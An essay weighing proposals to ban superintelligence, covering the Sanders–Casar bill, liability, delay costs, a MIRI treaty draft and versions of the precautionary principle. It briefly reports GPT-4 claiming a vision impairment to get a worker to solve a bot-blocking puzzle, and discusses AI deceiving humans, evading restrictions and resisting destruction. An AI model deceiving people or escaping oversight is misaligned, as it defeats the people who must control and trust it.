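Liability fails if everyone dies, since no one would survive to bring a lawsuit or hear it. The AI company's executives would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But they might accept a risk to their own lives that others would refuse, or think that a rival will build the system anyway.

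Shavell's analysis supports safety rules, which are weaker than a ban. Japan and the United States license nuclear plants even though an accident could bankrupt the owner. AI companies also know more about their models than officials do, which on Shavell's account favours lawsuits over safety rules.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should also charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $500 million. It also has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident small enough for the company to survive. If courts added $5 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay an extra $500 million, the same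 as the expected loss. The proposal depends on companies expecting a smaller accident to come first, because nobody would collect the added damages if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself.

### What would a delay cost?

Opponents of a ban point to the benefits people would lose while they waited. Before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro of ITIF argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a prohibition would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. He prefers oversight such as incident monitoring and audits. Incident monitoring works well for harms that people can survive and study, but it would come too late for an irreversible one.

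Advocates answer that people could keep useful AI tools without superintelligence. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. But the pause would cover the largest general models, which may be the most likely to produce those breakthroughs, so it could still delay them.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay to superintelligence would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of humanity, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points.

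On these assumptions, someone who puts the total risk at 1% should reject a ten-year delay, because it could remove at most that 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might accept the delay, but only if researchers would use the time to make superintelligence much safer. Delay looks better to people who are less optimistic about medicine or who count future generations.

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models the tradeoff between AI's economic benefits and the risk of extinction. In one version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If each doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, society should use AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster as people get richer, society should stop after about four and a half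 years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about a ban if they value extra income differently.

All these calculations assume that a ban would reduce the risk. If the United States stopped and another country built the same system just as soon and no more carefully, Americans would lose some benefits and be no safer.

### From a public statement to a bill

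The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its supporters called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

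In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes beyond the poll, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

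In March 2026 Sanders quoted both conditions in the findings of a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. In September he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which omits the conditions and so makes the ban permanent. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress but had support from employees of AI companies. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If Congress does not pass the bill by the end of its term in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has already suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive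 self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### What the bill would forbid

According to Stan, the bill counts an AI system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. An AI that was mediocre at most things would therefore still qualify if it could design and release an unstoppable plague.

The bill also forbids systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, and Roll Call between them describe five of the six:

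- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The phrase "could lead to" is broad. Better memory or greater skill at mathematics could also lead to superintelligence, so a company would depend on the list to know what the law forbids. A system with even one listed trait would be illegal. According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, or deploy it even inside their own company.

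The separate pause on advanced AI would start immediately and cover every system at or above the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, whether or not it had any of the traits.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial risk. An engineer who suspected that a model could hack into computers and kept training it might therefore be guilty even if they didn't want it to have that ability.

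In their early summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar also wanted the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would work only if officials found the system before it could resist them.

### Britain, the United Nations and a possible treaty

British legislators have their own bill to ban the development of superintelligence. A supporter quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons presented it as a matter of national security, describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of critical infrastructure. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

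The UN Security Council also held a session on AI in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act, but the American government refused to accept international control. Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Sanders and Casar's bill would instead require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

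The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, but let people keep using current AI applications. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Because the countries do not trust one another, they would track advanced chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than about sixteen Nvidia H100 processors.

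A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the training limit quickly. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. More efficient algorithms would weaken this protection, so MIRI wants to restrict research too.

MIRI bases its case for the agreement on experts' arguments that superintelligence could cause extinction, destabilise international relations or help malicious people. It does not require evidence that anyone has already been harmed, and it wants the restrictions to last until AI development can proceed without these risks.

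### Can a law ban something that does not exist?

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has called for an international treaty banning superintelligence. Kaplan replies in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". He regards AI that escapes control and wipes out humanity as a familiar science fiction theme.

However, legislators have banned things that did not exist. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a human being. And if Kaplan is right that superintelligence is a fantasy, a law that bans only superintelligence will not stop anyone from doing anything. The pause and the list of forbidden traits would still restrict what people do, because they affect systems people can build now.

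The objection is stronger if it means that nobody can write a usable definition of something they have never seen. A doctor could identify a cloned baby with a DNA test, but an inspector cannot safely let an AI system try to destroy humanity to find out whether it can. The other definition, which depends on beating humans in most domains or tasks, is also open to argument, since a court might have to decide which tasks count and whether the system must beat an ordinary adult or the best expert.

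According to Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. This is a good defence of letting a regulator decide which systems need approval, but a weaker one of prison sentences, because people must be able to know in advance what a criminal law prohibits. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague because it depended on whether a type of crime presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A defence lawyer could make much the same argument about a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

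### Do today's models already have the forbidden traits?

The bill's list of traits is meant to solve the problem of acting too late, since inspectors could look for these traits before a system became superintelligent. Schlangen objects that current models already have some of them. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

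Other evidence supports Schlangen on AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

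Deception requires even less capability. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

A supporter could accept all this and still argue that companies should not have these abilities because they are dangerous. But a great many chatbots can deceive people, so that argument is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A supporter could also point to the early summary, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal could be difficult, because the skill that makes a model good at writing software also helps it find security flaws, and its ability to predict what people believe also helps it mislead them.

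Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can weigh plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb. The bill sets no comparable threshold for deception or hacking ability. Schlangen's objection is convincing against the list as written, but not against a version that set a measurable threshold for each trait.

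### Could anyone lift the ban?

The AI scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, told its organisers that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is accurate only if a developer could meet the statement's conditions.

| Restriction | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
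| The American bill's ban on superintelligence | Never, unless Congress changes the law |
| The American bill's pause on advanced AI | When the new department has its staff and rules |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | When AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks |

The pause has the clearest condition, but politicians could manipulate it. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving jobs at the department empty, and one who liked AI could end it quickly with weak rules.

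The Statement does not specify who counts as a scientist or how many must agree to make a consensus. If a minority can block consensus, the ban could last indefinitely even after most researchers are satisfied. Politics can also keep a ban in place after scientists have finished their work. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and planned to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists devised a cautious method for setting catch limits, and the commission accepted it in 1994, but the suspension is still in force because many members oppose whaling altogether.

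Scientists have ended a research pause quickly before. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, they agreed that most of this work could resume under safety rules. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which let them learn about the risks without taking the largest ones.

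AI researchers could try something similar by studying how to control weaker systems. But anyone who dismisses smaller failures as poor guides to superintelligence would also have to dismiss successful control of weaker systems as poor evidence. Scientists may then never have grounds for a consensus without a mathematical proof or some other new kind of evidence. If weaker systems are good guides to stronger ones, scientists could eventually lift the ban, but people could also learn from small failures before a fatal one, which would weaken the case for prohibiting superintelligence in advance.

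## What does the precautionary principle require, and does it support a ban?

Many people who want to ban superintelligence before it exists rely on some form of the precautionary principle, whether or not they use the name. The mildest versions permit a ban but do not require one. The strictest version would forbid the ban as well as the AI, because a ban can also cause serious harm. Philosophers have developed versions between these extremes that can support banning a dangerous capability if people would lose little from the ban and it is unlikely to cause a disaster of its own.

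### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It bars governments from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

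If the same principle applied to AI, a government could not reject a ban on superintelligence merely because nobody had proved the danger, but it could still reject the ban as too expensive. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), the philosophers Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell point out that even someone who takes no precautions at all obeys the Rio version, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

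About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version of the principle at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

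In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes weak and strong readings of the principle. On a weak reading, governments may regulate without decisive evidence of harm, and he thinks no reasonable person could object to that. On the strong reading, they must regulate whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein also reports a finer classification by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, shown below with AI examples added in the right-hand column.

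| Stewart's version | Rule for activities that might cause substantial harm | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty must not prevent regulation | Congress may consider a ban without proof of danger |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level where anyone has found or predicted harm | Cap training well below the scale at which dangerous abilities appear |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Require every developer to use the best known safeguards |
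| Prohibitory | Forbid the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Ban superintelligence until developers show it is safe |

Only the prohibitory version leads to a ban, and developers can end that ban by showing that their system is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence follows this pattern fairly closely. Sanders and Casar's bill is stricter than any of Stewart's versions, because even a perfect proof of safety would not by itself end its ban on superintelligence.

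### How much evidence should trigger a ban?

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that every version of the principle has the same three parts, as Turner and Hartzell explain. The *damage condition* specifies the harm, the *knowledge condition* specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and the *remedy* is what they should do about it. Changing any of the three produces a different principle. AI bans and proposals fit the template like this:

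| Position | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification | Sexual images without consent | Years of recorded victims | Ban on selling and using |
| San Francisco's facial recognition ban | Wrongful arrests, mass surveillance | Error tests and harm from a similar tool | Ban on use by city departments |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Extinction or disempowerment | Theory, trends and tests of related abilities | Ban on building and possessing |
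| Kapoor and Narayanan on the same danger | Extinction or disempowerment | Too uncertain to justify restrictions | Research, monitoring and resilience |

The last two rows have the same damage condition because nobody in the debate disputes that extinction is serious enough to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the bill's remedy, partly because they think restrictions on AI are brittle. But they accept weak evidence for measures with small downsides and demand much better evidence for those with large downsides, so most of the dispute is about how much must be known before the state may forbid something.

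Turner and Hartzell show why it is hard to settle how much evidence of harm the precautionary principle should require. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity triggers the principle. If legislators demand solid evidence, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when they wanted to use it. A rule that bans must wait for recorded victims is an extreme case of this second problem, so it is not precautionary, even if its supporters call it cautious.

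Uncertainty also makes it harder to choose a remedy. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm while the activity continues, and repairing damage afterwards. A ban on superintelligence is an example of the first, and better safeguards, resilient hospitals and a compensation fund would be examples of the other three, respectively. Someone who doesn't know how an AI system might cause a disaster will struggle to know which remedy would work.

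### A ban in numbers

Suppose legislators must either ban an AI system or allow it. The numbers here are invented. A ban causes a loss of 10 whether or not the system is dangerous, because people go without its benefits. Allowing the system causes no loss if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous.

| | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
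| Ban | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 |

A legislator who wants the smallest *expected loss* multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. If the system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, allowing it has an expected loss of 10, the same as banning it. The ban is better only if the chance is above 1%.

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it favours the ban, whose worst loss is 10, over allowing the system, whose worst loss is 1,000. *Minimax regret* compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice available in the same circumstances. Allowing a dangerous system loses 1,000 when a ban would have lost only 10, a regret of 990. The regret from banning a safe system is only 10, so this rule also favours the ban.

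Neither rule uses probabilities, so both would favour the ban even if the chance of danger were one in a million and the expected loss from allowing the system were only 0.001. People who agree about every number in the table can disagree about the ban because they use different rules.

Now suppose the ban might backfire, for instance by driving the work to a less careful country or by depriving doctors of the only system that could have stopped a pandemic. If it does, the ban leads to a loss of 1,000, while allowing the system would have led to none.

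| | Safe | Dangerous | Ban backfires | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |

Maximin no longer favours either option, because both could lose 1,000. Minimax regret now narrowly favours allowing the system, but it would favour the ban again if the loss from a backfiring ban were 980 instead of 1,000. Only expected loss still gives an answer that does not depend on such small differences, and it needs probabilities. If the ban has a 5% chance of backfiring, the chance that the system is dangerous must be above about 6% to justify the ban.

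### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it "leads in no direction at all". A legislator who must prevent every plausible risk can neither allow an AI system, because it might be dangerous, nor ban it, because the ban might backfire.

His examples come from ordinary regulation. Requiring long tests of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients die while waiting for good ones. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. The American government once considered cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five to more than a hundred a year, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some water companies and leave their customers drinking from private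 wells that were more contaminated.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits could distort judgements about AI. For example, people who have watched films about murderous robots might worry more about that danger than about an unknown patient who will die in 2040 because a ban delayed a cure.

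Maximin can count against a ban even if the ban would never backfire. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is to poison the animals and lose the lake anyway. An AI ban that might fail has the same structure, because people could give up the benefits and still suffer the catastrophe. The worst loss would be 1,010 with the ban and 1,000 without it, so maximin would favour allowing the system even if the ban had a 99.9% chance of working, although minimax regret would still favour the ban.

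Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs argues that strong precaution does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. He understands it as putting the burden of proof on companies, so that they research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. If companies may sell anything that hasn't been proved harmful, they have a reason not to look for harm.

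The reply works well for narrow bans. San Francisco's police could investigate crimes without facial recognition, so banning it was very unlikely to cause a disaster comparable to mass surveillance. Supporters of a superintelligence ban have more to prove, because they have to argue that delayed cures, a careless foreign rival or a war over enforcement would be less bad or less likely than the catastrophe they fear.

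### Is precaution incoherent?

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued more formally that no serious version of the precautionary principle can work as a decision rule, because each conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice.

The conflict is clearest between two of his assumptions. The precautionary one is that if two policies could lead to equally terrible outcomes, we should choose the one less likely to do so. The other is that a difference in the chances of lesser outcomes can exactly balance a small enough difference in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would probably cure cancer, while another has a 0.9999% chance and would cure nothing. A legislator who accepts the precautionary assumption must choose the second policy. If she also thinks that some benefit would exactly make up for the extra 0.0001 percentage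 points of risk, then when the first policy offers that benefit, she must regard the two as equally good and yet still prefer the second, which is a contradiction.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* rejects three of Peterson's premises. One objection is that the terrible outcome and the lesser ones may be incommensurable, so that no number of lesser ones can outweigh the terrible one. Someone might think that no number of cured headaches could justify any increase in the risk of human extinction. This makes the principle coherent, but it has a serious drawback, because the same person would have to reject a cure for cancer if it raised the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

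In another reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall says that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, rank them and compare their probabilities. Defenders of precaution want a principle for cases where they cannot do this, and superintelligence is probably one of them. Peterson's argument is strongest against people who would never accept a greater risk of catastrophe for any benefit, and much weaker against a rule that requires companies to meet a safety standard before they proceed.

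### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Manson criticized a version he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions against any catastrophe that is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish people for believing out of fear. Turner and Hartzell report that Manson raised a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, which is that the precautions themselves could always lead to a catastrophe. For example, banning an AI system because it might destroy humanity could remove the only means of deflecting an asteroid.

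Using expected loss doesn't avoid the problem. If the loss in the first table were 10 trillion instead of 1,000, the ban would be better whenever the chance of danger exceeded one in a trillion. An advocate could therefore justify almost any ban by imagining a large enough disaster, much as a longtermist can outweigh any present injury by counting enough future people.

The usual solution is to consider only credible threats. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by scientific criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. The EU's courts also refuse to let governments act on purely hypothetical risks. But Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability, even if they say nobody can estimate it.

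Most people who warn of catastrophic risk from AI think its probability is much higher than one in a trillion, so the objection refutes them only if they are badly wrong about the evidence. It does refute anyone who says that the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify a ban.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Maximin looks foolish as a general rule, but the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it is sensible in special circumstances. He asks readers to choose between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take the second gamble, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

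Gardiner adapted his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is reasonable when:

1. nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities;
2. the people deciding care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the threats are realistic.

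Superintelligence clearly meets the third condition and probably meets the first. Whether it meets the fourth depends on evidence about AI. The second is the hardest to meet, because a person with an incurable disease may care about what superintelligence could add to life more than almost anything else, even if someone healthy and comfortable doesn't care much about it. Sunstein makes a similar objection about climate change, where he thinks the cost of eliminating the worst case is too high for anyone to disregard. He adds that people hardly need a theory to justify precautions that cost almost nothing.

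The American bill also has difficulty meeting the second condition because of the word "guarantees". The gambler who takes the $50 gamble cannot be shot, but Americans could still die if their country banned superintelligence and another country built it. A treaty obeyed by every country capable of building superintelligence would fit Gardiner's conditions better than a law in one country.

The EU's ban on nudification easily satisfies the second condition, since it gives up almost nothing of value. But justifying the ban does not require maximin, because the harm is already happening and its probability is not in doubt.

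### Making the ban pass its own test

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, developed a version of the principle to answer Sunstein's objection that it leads to paralysis. Steel's version says that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act on serious threats, but it sets two limits on the response. *Consistency* means that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

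To apply this, legislators decide what level of safety they want, then look for the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent results. In the second table, a standard that required only possibility would both require a ban, to prevent the dangerous system, and forbid one, because the ban might backfire. Legislators would therefore have to raise the standard, perhaps by counting only threats with a known mechanism and some support from tests. If the danger from the AI met that standard and the danger from the ban did not, Steel's principle would support the ban.

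For superintelligence, the precautionary principle requires comparing two anticipated harms by the same standard. Advocates of a ban would have to show that the danger of superintelligence escaping control is better supported than the danger of a ban causing an equal disaster, though they would not have to prove that the escape will happen. Opponents would have to meet the same standard. Castro's prediction that a ban would give China a strategic advantage is not enough unless he can show why the result would be comparable to extinction.

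A permanent ban has a harder time meeting the efficiency requirement, because legislators would have to choose licensing if it reduced the danger just as well. Advocates of a ban could answer that no inspector can safely test a system able to destroy humanity. They would then have to explain why the ban should continue after someone finds a safe way to test one.

A temporary pause also lets legislators learn more before they choose between allowing a system and banning it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when people expect to learn more. Suppose that allowing a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,000, a ban causes a loss of 10, and a pause causes a loss of 1. Suppose also that research during the pause will show whether the system is dangerous, so that legislators can then allow a safe system with no further loss or ban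 a dangerous one. If the chance of danger is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 for allowing the system, 10 for banning it and 1.05 for pausing first. On these numbers, the pause is best whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.1% and 90%.

This is a strong argument for waiting, even for people with no special dislike of risk. But it depends on the research succeeding. If a pause ends with everyone as uncertain as before, legislators will have accepted the drawbacks of delay and will still have to choose.

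### Sunstein's later defence of precaution

Sunstein has since defended precaution against some catastrophes. In *Maximin* (2020), he still called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but he described four conditions that would make it attractive. His 2024 article considers what regulators should do under *Knightian uncertainty*, when they know what might happen but cannot assign probabilities to it.

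Sunstein thinks regulators can often make progress by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by preventing it. In his view, they should use maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when one option's worst case is far worse than the others' and the cautious option gives up little. They should be reluctant to use it when the technology might produce what he calls "miracles". He also points out that a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes could ruin itself by paying to eliminate each of them. It would then have no money left for dangers it knew to be likely.

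He thinks people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. More often, they can give a range, which may be enough to decide. In the first table, the ban is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If experts agreed only that the chance was between 2% and 30%, legislators could choose the ban without knowing anything more. If the range were 0.1% to 20%, they would need to know more, and further research would be worth funding.

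Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when people face a catastrophe of unknown probability and cannot prudently wait to learn more. He lists AI among his examples. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". This is a considerable concession from the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, but he does not say that the measures should include a ban. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

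Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, finds a similar problem in cost-benefit analysis, the usual method of American regulators. He gives runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented disaster whose probability may be impossible to quantify, and warns that leaving such disasters out could seriously distort the analysis. An economist who quantifies the benefits of AI but mentions the risk of catastrophe only in a footnote is in effect counting that risk as zero.

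### From uncertainty to a duty to regulate AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments have long regulated pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also thinks a great many existing laws would be invalid if a state could not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

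Tokson also argues that the estimates are better than guesses. A forecaster can separately estimate the chances that someone builds a superhuman AI, that it pursues goals contrary to human interests and that it then wipes people out, and then multiply the three. Past events can guide each estimate. For example, engineers have already built systems that outperform people at particular tasks, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

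Multiplying the three estimates is legitimate if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it also multiplies their errors. For example, estimates of 50%, 20% and 10% give a 1% chance of extinction. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%. In the first table, some values in that range favour the ban and others favour allowing the system.

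Tokson's two arguments are also hard to combine. If the estimates are reliable, a legislator can use expected loss and does not need maximin. If they are unreliable, they can show at most that the threat is credible enough for maximin to apply. A credible threat may be enough for Tokson, since he wants "meaningful regulation" and supported a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. He accepts that AI's benefits might outweigh its harms, and he does not argue for a ban.

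*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. The paper bases this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. On this argument, a state must protect people from threats to their lives, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible.

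The right to life gives this argument an advantage over the Rio Declaration, which concerns the environment. It also fits the view that exposing someone to a serious risk without consent can violate their rights. The weaker premise is that precaution binds every state. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle means, and the American government has resisted it. In 2002 John Graham, who then oversaw regulation at the White House, said that the United States supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Even if the duty exists, a state would have to ban superintelligence only if milder measures, such as licensing or compulsory safety tests, could not protect people's lives.

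### One model at a time

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that precaution would lead politicians to ban AI. Her article *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* responds to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. They consider four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might be unable to build such AI, people might ban it, its goals might turn out to be harmless, or people might reliably detect and stop dangerous systems. Vredenburgh examines how the second, a ban, might come about.

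The precautionary principle is difficult to apply because it does not specify how many decisions to consider together. Suppose legislators take precautions whenever the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%, and companies release a hundred models, each of which adds a 0.05% chance. If legislators assess each model separately, they will allow all of them, because each risk is far below the threshold. Together, however, the models have almost a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so legislators who consider the whole series have a reason to stop it before the first release.

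Comparing expected losses partly avoids this difficulty. If banning the whole series would mean giving up benefits worth 10, that is 0.1 per model. Each model has an expected loss of 0.5, so a ban is better whether legislators consider one model or all hundred. But they must divide the benefits among the models as carefully as the risks. Vredenburgh worries that politicians will look at the obvious benefits of the next model and its tiny extra risk, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic about their ability to think further ahead.

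Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely than reflection to produce a ban, but Vredenburgh sees a moral problem in relying on one. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban uses the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator who keeps the rules weak only to help the economy does not use anyone in this way, but it is then largely a matter of luck whether the accident is bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive. People who want bans to wait for victims need not hope for any, so they do not commit the same wrong, but they too depend on humanity surviving the first accident.

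### Catastrophes that accumulate

Some disasters might give no such warning. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI catastrophes, which are sudden and large, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse. A superintelligence that kills everyone would be decisive. Vredenburgh compares accumulative catastrophes to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early problems did not lead to stricter rules. By the time the failures were too large to ignore, the whole system was fragile.

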